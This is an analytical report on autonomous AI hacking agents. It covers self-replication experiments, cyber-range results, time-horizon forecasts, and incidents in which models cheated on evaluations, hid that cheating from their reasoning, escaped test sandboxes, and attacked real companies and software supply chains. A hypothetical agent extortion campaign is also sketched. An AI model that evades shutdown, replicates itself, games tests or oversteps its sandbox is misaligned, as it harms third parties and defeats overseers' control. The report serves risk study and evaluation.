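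The agent has to set up and maintain infrastructure, above all machines powerful enough to run its model. It could use a commercial AI service instead, but the provider could cut it off. Ee and colleagues guess that the first suitable model would need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100s, specialised chips for data centres, along with ordinary servers for the agents and a network that conceals their location. This requirement should shrink, because the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of two or three a year. The replication tests described below provide direct evidence that agents can install a model on a new machine.

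Coordination means keeping many copies of the agent working to one plan. A central controller is simple to run, but defenders who find it can stop all the copies at once. Copies that make decisions among themselves are harder to stop but also harder to coordinate, and they may interfere with each other inside the same network. The size of the model adds to the difficulty. The parameters of a leading open-weight model take up 150 to 800 gigabytes, compared with less than four megabytes for WannaCry, a worm that caused worldwide damage in 2017. An agent would therefore probably leave its model outside the victim's network and direct a small program inside, and defenders may notice the traffic between them. GTG-1002 showed that many instances can work on one campaign, but its human-built framework did much of the coordinating.

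An agent must also acquire money, which it can earn, beg for or steal, and computing power, which it can buy or steal. The practical obstacles are often legal and physical. Banks and large cloud companies check their customers' identities, and a bank account has to belong to a person or a registered company. Criminals also have to launder their proceeds before they can safely spend them. North Korean workers who used AI tools to get and perform remote jobs at more than 320 companies still needed people in the United States to look after their laptops.

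Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with a large online following, became a millionaire on paper after an investor gave it $50,000 and a stranger gave it a share of a new cryptocurrency. The novelty probably attracted these donors, so the case shows little about whether an agent could support itself.

Ee and colleagues treat evading detection and evading shutdown as one tactic, though they are separate problems. The agent has to hide from its victims and also from the owners of the machines it runs on, who may notice an unexplained load. It can survive being found if it has working copies elsewhere. But moving a very large model creates traffic that defenders may spot, and a captured copy lets them study the agent's weaknesses. The evidence so far is mostly about whether models try to avoid shutdown, rather than whether they could hold out against experienced defenders. In simulated settings,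 some models have sabotaged the code meant to stop them, as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* recounts.

Finally, the agent may need to adapt and improve itself as defenders block its methods. The cheaper way is to leave the model alone and improve what surrounds it, such as by writing better tools or running more copies. GPT-5, for example, performed much better at hacking in a scaffold built by the security company XBOW than in its developer's own tests. But people built that scaffold, and an agent that rewrites its own mid-campaign risks breaking something. Retraining the model could bring larger gains but costs much more. Ee and colleagues think it implausible that a rogue agent could train a better successor from scratch, since that costs a leading company $100 million to $1 billion. An operator can send out a new version, so self-improvement matters most for an agent without an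 operator.

### Tests of replication

Replication, in which an agent copies itself to another machine, draws on several of these tactics and is the best documented by experiments. AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, divided it into small tasks: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's parameters, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when given ten attempts at each. The tested agents could set up machines through cloud providers' interfaces but completely failed the identity checks.

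AISI scored each task separately, so its results didn't show whether a model could complete the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent one instruction and a vulnerable server to attack. The agent had to break in, obtain login details, copy a model and its scaffold across, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

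Air and colleagues tested four open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and three of them copied themselves. The percentages below leave out runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
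| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Air and colleagues also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These models cannot copy their own parameters, which stay on the developers' servers, so their task was to install a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 16% of its runs, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest, or about 15% of all its runs.

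A copy could also continue the attack. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different kind of flaw each time. It made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell with each copy, from 19% for the first to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If the steps were independent and each copy had one try, it would complete the chain about once in a thousand attempts.

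The conditions were much easier than a real attacker would face. The researchers had planted one simple flaw in each server and added no defences. In the demonstration across several countries, every server had a powerful AI chip, which an ordinary office server lacks, and the researchers had set the address of the next target in advance. O'Reilly, an outside expert, told Futurism that he knew of no one who had done this with locally run language models outside the laboratory.

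Even so, the result weakens the assumption that models are too large to copy to new machines during an attack, because Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single chip. Some agents also found, without being told, that they could download the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine.

### An imagined campaign

The five tactics depend on one another. Suppose, for example, that a criminal group sends an agent to extort money from a large bank within six months. The group starts the agent on rented servers, using an open-weight model, and pays for eight weeks of computing. It then breaks off contact so that nobody can trace the agent back to the group.

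The agent starts several copies of itself. One studies the bank's staff and systems, another looks for flaws in the bank's software, and a third tracks the budget. If the copies cannot share their findings, two of them may probe the same system and alert the bank's security team before the attack has properly begun.

In the sixth week, a copy of the agent breaks into the bank. Without strong offensive skills, the campaign would have ended at the bank's outer defences, however well the agent managed its servers. But breaking in does not pay for computing. When the eight weeks end, the hosting company switches off any agent that has not found money or other machines, even if it still has access to the bank.

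Suppose the agent is running on a university's computers that it has taken over, and in the tenth week an administrator notices the load and shuts them down. If the agent has no copy elsewhere, the campaign ends. A backup can continue if it also has the record of the campaign, but with the model alone it would have to start again from reconnaissance.

The bank then repairs the flaw and changes its passwords. This locks out an agent that can only repeat its first method, but one that adapts may find another way in. By the fifth month, it has copied the customer records and demanded a ransom, which the bank pays. The agent still has to convert the ransom into a form of payment that a computing supplier accepts, perhaps through an account that requires proof of identity. If it cannot, it will soon lose the computing it runs on, despite having the money to pay for it.

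A human helper who knows nothing about hacking could keep the campaign going at most of these points by paying a bill, renting a server or opening an account, but could not get the agent past the bank's defences. A criminal group willing to accept some risk of being traced can therefore use an agent that falls well short of a HACCA, as long as it is good at attacking.

### When a tool becomes a threat actor

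As long as the group can direct or stop the agent, it is a tool, though far more independent than ordinary malware. If its operators can no longer direct, change or stop it and it continues to act, Ee and colleagues consider the agent itself a threat actor. The group in the example deliberately moved toward this when it broke off contact.

Operators could also lose control by accident or through sabotage. One possible cause is misalignment, where the agent pursues something other than what its operator intended because its design is flawed or its goals shift as it works. Ee and colleagues imagine an agent that is sent to disrupt a foreign military network but spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. A rival might also take over the agent, for example by feeding it false instructions or seizing the channel that controls it. Or several agents might each work as designed but interact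 badly, so that small errors build up into outages that nobody planned. Even ordinary malware can spread further than intended, as Stuxnet did when it was written to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities but reached computers in several other countries.

Losing control of an agent would not by itself make it a lasting threat. Ee and colleagues expect that early HACCAs might fail to cover their own costs and soon stop operating. To persist, an agent would have to keep to its goals over time, resist its developer's attempts to regain control, and lack or disable any built-in means of stopping it. Ee and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which rogue agents survive on poorly protected machines but steady pressure from the authorities keeps their numbers down, as it does with cybercriminals today. Once an agent had hidden copies of itself in many countries, removing it permanently would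 require cooperation between cloud companies, police forces and rival governments.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would require an AI system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report describes early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make such an outcome possible, and notes wide disagreement about how likely it is.

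The Palisade experiment concerns only the first of these conditions, since the researchers told the agent to replicate. Air and colleagues cite other work on whether models replicate without being told to. In one study, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals, who would have their own motives for making an agent replicate.

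### Does hacking skill produce a self-sustaining agent?

The definition of a HACCA suggests that a high hacking score does not mean a fully autonomous agent is close. If an agent needs a basic level of every ability, it becomes possible only when the slowest ability to develop reaches that level, and further progress in hacking may not make that happen sooner.

The Palisade results support this for the models tested. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took control of the server more often than Qwen3.6-27B but produced a working copy less than half as often. Air and colleagues found that models generally hacked the target at high rates, but GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs. The largest drop in success for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B came after the break-in, when a second agent took over the copying and often failed to find the model's files.

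The gap can close quickly, though. Opus went from 16% to 81% in one release. The missing skills were largely those of an ordinary programmer or system administrator, such as installing software, handling large files and working out why a program will not start. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve these skills, regardless of their use in cyberattacks.

Hacking can also make up for some of the missing abilities. An agent that can break into a cloud customer's account may need neither a bank account nor proof of identity, and Ee and colleagues consider such theft one of the easier ways for a HACCA to obtain computing. But the rightful owner can revoke stolen access at any time, so an agent that steals computing instead of paying for it has to stay hidden.

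A hacking score alone is poor evidence that an agent could sustain itself, but it would be unwise to assume that the operational abilities lag far behind. The ability to survive determined opposition has been tested the least. Air and colleagues ended their chain after three copies, when the last one was running and able to attack further targets. Nobody had tried to stop the chain before then, so the experiment does not indicate how long a copy would last if someone did.

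## Cyber ranges and time horizons, November 2025 to May 2026

Palisade's experiment dealt with what keeps an agent running. Evaluators had more evidence about the offensive half of the HACCA definition, particularly about whether a model could complete a long attack. AISI studied this by counting the attack steps that models completed in cyber ranges and by estimating the models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

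### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI divides the route into 32 steps, so a run that stops halfway still gets a score. The weaknesses are common ones, such as unpatched software, wrong settings and reused passwords, and the valve-maker had at least two of them.

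Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The agent must get through ordinary office systems before it reaches the controls.

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) published the first large comparison on both ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, testing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest from Anthropic, completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

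Progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, which puts that model's gain at about 6 steps per tenfold increase. If that trend continued, a billion tokens would bring it to about 22 steps, ten short of the end. Folkerts and colleagues saw no plateau, but they tested only up to 100 million tokens.

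An attacker needs no special skill to raise the token budget, and the first increases are cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs on narrow hacking tasks, capped at 50 million tokens, cost around $10 on average and under $60 at most. But because performance rises with the logarithm of the budget, each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the last. A better model avoids that cost by getting further on the same budget.

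Step counts can overstate a model's progress. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that an expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole range, which leaves more than half of the work in the last ten steps. AISI's later reports give about 20 hours for the whole range.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached the end in three and averaged 22 steps. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

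A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported much better results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which Anthropic had supplied. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that AISI tested two checkpoints. A developer that tests an early version of a model and releases a later one may therefore understate the released model's capabilities.

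The published results for GPT-5.5 also differ. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5*, gives AISI's result as one full completion in ten attempts. The Decoder's account of AISI's own report gives two, and AISI's May report gives three.

| Model | Reported by | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | AISI, April | 3 of 10 | None |
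| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 1 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Decoder | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May | 3 of 10 | Not reported |

It is unclear why the three figures for GPT-5.5 differ. The token budget was 100 million each time, so it does not explain the difference. OpenAI says AISI had access to two versions of the model, one close to the released product and one that refused fewer hacking requests. The figures may come from different versions or from repeated runs.

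These differences may be largely due to chance, since ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. The figures for GPT-5.5 are therefore all consistent with one underlying rate. The rise from three to six for Mythos Preview would be weak evidence of improvement on its own, but the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

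In OpenAI's own range tests, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, which an agent with a 10% success rate would do more than 80% of the time. Irregular also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI on 11 long scenarios. The model solved seven of them at least once, but on average succeeded in only 26% of its attempts. An attacker who can retry unnoticed benefits from a model that succeeds occasionally, but the average success rate matters more against a defender who reacts to a failed attempt.

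OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.5 as Critical. In another OpenAI test, the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. It found credible flaws but did not turn any into a complete working exploit without help. OpenAI attributed this mainly to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue further.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not stay exceptional for long. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously break into a weakly defended company network. The paper discusses a joint assessment published in July by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

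### How a time horizon is calculated

A range has a fixed length, so it cannot put a model that fails everywhere and a model that always succeeds on one scale. METR developed the time horizon for that purpose, first for software engineering. The method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths and find out how long each takes a human expert.
2. Run the model on every task several times and record its success rate.
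3. Fit a curve that relates success to the length of the task.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The curve is S-shaped when task lengths are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Its simplest form is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert takes, H is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the curve falls gently, the 80% horizon can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a 50% horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes on software tasks but an 80% horizon of 55 minutes.

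Time horizons are measured by how long a task would take a human expert. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of programming agents, points out that the horizon is also not the time an agent can work unattended.

An early attempt to apply the method to hacking, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), combined five benchmarks whose tasks ranged from half a second to 25 hours. It found that horizons doubled about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of about six minutes. The author called the work a rough research note.

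AISI applied the method to its own narrow hacking tasks, self-contained exercises like the CTFs described earlier. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It generally uses the 80% level and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so that results for old and new models are comparable. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, was 16 minutes. This means AISI expects the model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's and the model gets the same token budget.

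AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% level. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months at the 80% level, for models since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Horizons grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

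Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used the 50% level and a budget of two million tokens.

The recent estimates agree reasonably well given how differently the two teams worked. When AISI tested how much its figure depended on any one model by leaving out one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months over roughly the same period. This agreement supports a doubling time of around half a year or less, but not an exact figure. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's February trend, and AISI could not tell whether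 they were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

### What the token budget does to the trend

All of these horizons depend on the token budget. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The increase is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate.

AISI found a larger effect over a wider range of token caps. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, equivalent to more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. The cap has this effect because it cuts off long tasks, which determine the task length at which success rates fall.

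The larger token budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models make better use of long runs. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would cut a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking tasks and found that the newer ones solved harder tasks, succeeded on them more consistently and needed fewer tokens for those they could solve. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap.

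AISI keeps the low cap for its long-term trend because without it the newest models succeed too often for their time horizons to be calculated. The published trend therefore measures progress consistently under tight limits, but it is a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could get from the best model.

Larger token budgets do not always help. No model that AISI had tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, but two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined stopped improving before the limit of 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skills to get further. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average short of completion, so a lack of tokens alone probably does not explain its four failures in ten attempts. All these results may have been raised by the fact that the models learned when they had completed a task. An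 attacker often gets that feedback when breaking into a machine, but not when deciding whether a stolen document is the valuable one.

### Extending the line to a whole campaign

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the horizon after t months is H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d), where H0 is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. Reaching a target horizon H therefore takes d × log₂(H/H0) months, which is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time.

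The dates below extrapolate from a 50% time horizon of 3 hours in February 2026, using AISI's two doubling times. Three hours is a reasonable starting point because Lyptus found roughly that horizon for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that month. One possible target is a working month, which *The Customer Is the Builder* counts as 167 hours. Another is a campaign at RAND's level OC3, the minimum for a HACCA, which would take about 5,000 hours of work if ten professionals spent three months on it.

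| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at d = 8 | Wait at d = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 46 months, to December 2029 | 27 months, to May 2028 |
| A campaign of 5,000 hours | 10.7 | 86 months, to April 2033 | 50 months, to April 2030 |

Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months falls between the two and gives waits of 33 and 61 months. The calculation combines a starting point at the 50% level with a growth rate that AISI measured at the 80% level, so it assumes both horizons grow at the same pace.

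The HACCA report of March 2026 used the same formula for its forecast of 2028 to 2030. Its target was a 50% time horizon of one month, which it counted as about 192 hours. It used METR's software results as a stand-in for operational skills, starting from GPT-5.2's horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025. The target is 4.9 doublings away from that horizon, and at seven months per doubling it would be reached in late 2028. For hacking, the report started from an AISI horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025, which requires 7.2 doublings of eight months each and leads to spring 2030.

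The later date assumed a doubling time of 8 months, which AISI had already revised to 4.7. With the revised figure, the same calculation gives spring 2028. The report defines a HACCA by its ability to do what ten experienced people do in several months, but it forecasts when an agent could do what one person does in one month. A 5,000-hour target would be 26 times as large and, with the report's own starting points and rates, would move the forecast later, to between mid-2031 and mid-2033.

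The choice of target therefore matters as much as the rate. In the table, switching the target from the working month to the campaign multiplies the wait by 1.84, while switching from the faster rate to the slower one multiplies it by 1.70. Evaluators can improve their estimate of the rate by testing more models, but this will not settle the target, which depends on how the work of a campaign divides.

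There is a good case for the smaller target of one working month. Ten people with 5,000 hours of work divide it among themselves, and an agent can do the same, as GTG-1002's framework did when it gave small jobs to separate instances of Claude. On this view, an agent needs a horizon only as long as the longest piece of work that it cannot split. But someone has to divide the work, remember in the third month what a copy learned in the first, and notice when the plan has stopped working. In GTG-1002's case, people had built the software that did this. Nobody has measured a horizon for such coordination, but if it is itself a task that lasts for months, one working month is too low a target.

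If a campaign depends on ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, and any failure ends it, the campaign succeeds about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Some failures may end a campaign, since a failed exploit may alert the target. Other steps, such as developing the exploit on the attacker's own machines, allow as many retries as the attacker can pay for. The HACCA report notes both points, and adds that cheaper computing could make autonomous cyber agents possible sooner even if time horizons stopped growing.

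### When the tests became too short

The 3-hour starting point was out of date within weeks. By May 2026, AISI could no longer estimate the newest models' time horizons with any precision, because the models had solved nearly all of its tasks.

Only six tasks in the suite took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them under the cap, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the cap.

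Saturation is especially a problem for time horizons, because estimating one requires tasks that the model often fails. If a model still succeeds on the longest task, its horizon is probably longer than that task, but we can't tell from the data whether it is 15 hours or 150. AISI's estimates for both models therefore have very high upper limits. The six long tasks also have few human timings, so one slow or fast expert can shift the result. With so few tasks, one that happens to suit the models can also have a large effect on the estimate.

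The problem also affects projections for programming agents. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours, following its data source's rule. This keeps unreliable estimates out of the trend, but it also leaves out the models needed to tell whether the trend has changed.

Saturation makes the extrapolation harder to trust, because it could be wrong in either direction. If the two models' true horizons are much longer than 12 hours, they are only a few doublings from a working month. Even starting from AISI's estimate of 14 hours with the larger budget, reaching a month would take 3.6 doublings, or 17 months at the faster rate. But the models may do well on long puzzles and deteriorate quickly on work that lasts for weeks, and AISI could not detect this with any task in the suite. AISI responded by building new ranges and adding defences to them.

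### Realistic networks and unreliable agents

The ranges were less saturated but still had no active defence. That matters because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed in March that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Completing a range is also good evidence only if the agent followed the test's rules, and whether agents did so became a serious concern that summer.

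*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), published in June, offered a less flattering picture. The team, from Fudan University in China, built and published two sets of tests. One has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including some that were unknown until the team found them. The other has eight company-like networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of these lie on a route that an attacker can use, and the rest are decoys. Some networks have antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that exist to catch intruders) or another AI agent that acts as a defender and reacts to suspicious activity.

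The evaluation covered six combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored highest. Given only an address to start from, it solved an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. It solved 28.2% and 43.9% of them, respectively, at least once in three attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15% inside the networks, excluding 12 runs that ended because it refused.

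The gap between GPT-5.5's average and its best of three attempts arises because it did not always use the skills it had. Of the 31 web flaws it found, it found 14 in only one of its three attempts. On one network, it tried a ready-made exploit against a vulnerable service and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

The agents also had trouble using one success to reach the next. In a typical failure, an agent took over a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords, one of which would have opened the firm's code repository. The source code of another program, stored there, contained an exploitable flaw. Neither the six systems nor PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, completed this route. Agents also spent much of their time on machines with no useful weakness, and a map of the network did little to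 help several of them. When Liu, Dai and colleagues also named specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3%, which suggests that choosing where to look limited it more than carrying out each attack.

Defences slowed the agents but did not stop them. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, some agents altered it and regained access. But the agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which would have given real defenders a good chance to respond.

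These scores are not directly comparable with AISI's. Liu, Dai and colleagues stopped each run after two hours, and allowed at most 500 actions inside the networks and 150 against a web application. Judging by AISI's results, longer runs would probably have scored higher. The tests also leave out deceptive messages to staff and attacks on cloud accounts, so they cover only some of the ways into a real company. More time might not make the agents quieter or more consistent, however, and how much those weaknesses matter depends on the victim. An agent that succeeds three times in ten would break into about three of ten firms like the valve-maker, and could probably try the other seven again, but at the bank its first failed attempt might alert the security team.

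## Cyber tests that broke their rules or reached real systems, July to October 2026

A hacking score is hard to trust if the agent found the hidden string by going outside the exercise. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal in a way the testers didn't mean to allow. The label doesn't imply an intent to deceive, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

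The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol (a newer OpenAI model) in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, and probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI concluded that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

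AISI used another language model to read the record of each run and flag suspicious actions. It probably missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. Asking the models about their cheating was even less reliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. There was often no sign of cheating in their written reasoning either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

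Cheating can raise a capability score because the grader checks only the submitted string. An agent that cannot reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program but finds the answer online gets the same score as one that can. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had succeeded unnoticed, they could have added up to 14 percentage points to its success rate. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, and knows of no successful cheat in its published results. Discarding the affected runs does not fully solve the problem, because the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have solved the task honestly. According to AISI, cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in this way.

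The ExploitGym agents that used a different flaw from the one supplied weren't cheating, since they still had to exploit a real one. A more worrying case arose when AISI accidentally made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

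### Intrusions during developers' tests

That same month, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had breached its systems. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal hacking evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The agents had been working on difficult ExploitGym problems, and The Decoder reports that they were looking for a solution to the benchmark. AISI had described this kind of cheating, but here the agents broke into another company's systems to do it. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but evaluators commonly switch such safeguards off.

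On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, after searching about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber test. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a group of transcripts the search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company, which Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* identifies as Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic describes what followed:

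| Model | What it did to real systems | What it made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, the main public store of Python programs; 15 systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that the internet was simulated |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
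| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | First decided that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised that the systems were real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had tried to abandon the task but could not |

Irregular made the same mistake in a test of an OpenAI model. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, according to OpenAI's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). The model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

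Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express covered Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. Later in September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. Help Net Security counts this among the incidents that occurred during testing.

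### AISI's own incident

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The developers' filters were off. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour.

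AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. It set up attack infrastructure reachable from the internet, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the attack failed because of how the model configured its server.

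The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that the figures 17 and 2 are counts of actions, not rates. AISI's figures allow a rough comparison by run: Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). But some runs had faulty instructions, and AISI has not shown that the two models worked under matching conditions. The runs also influenced one another. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same exercise and left accounts for them, which later agents found and used.

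Most of the 19 actions came from a few connected sequences, mainly by one Mythos 5 agent. It spent 34 hours on a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people install. After failing to solve the range by the intended route, the agent searched the internet for anything related to it. Because some names happened to match, it found two software developers with no connection to AISI. It wrongly concluded that malicious code in one developer's open-source project would reach a machine inside the range through an automatic update.

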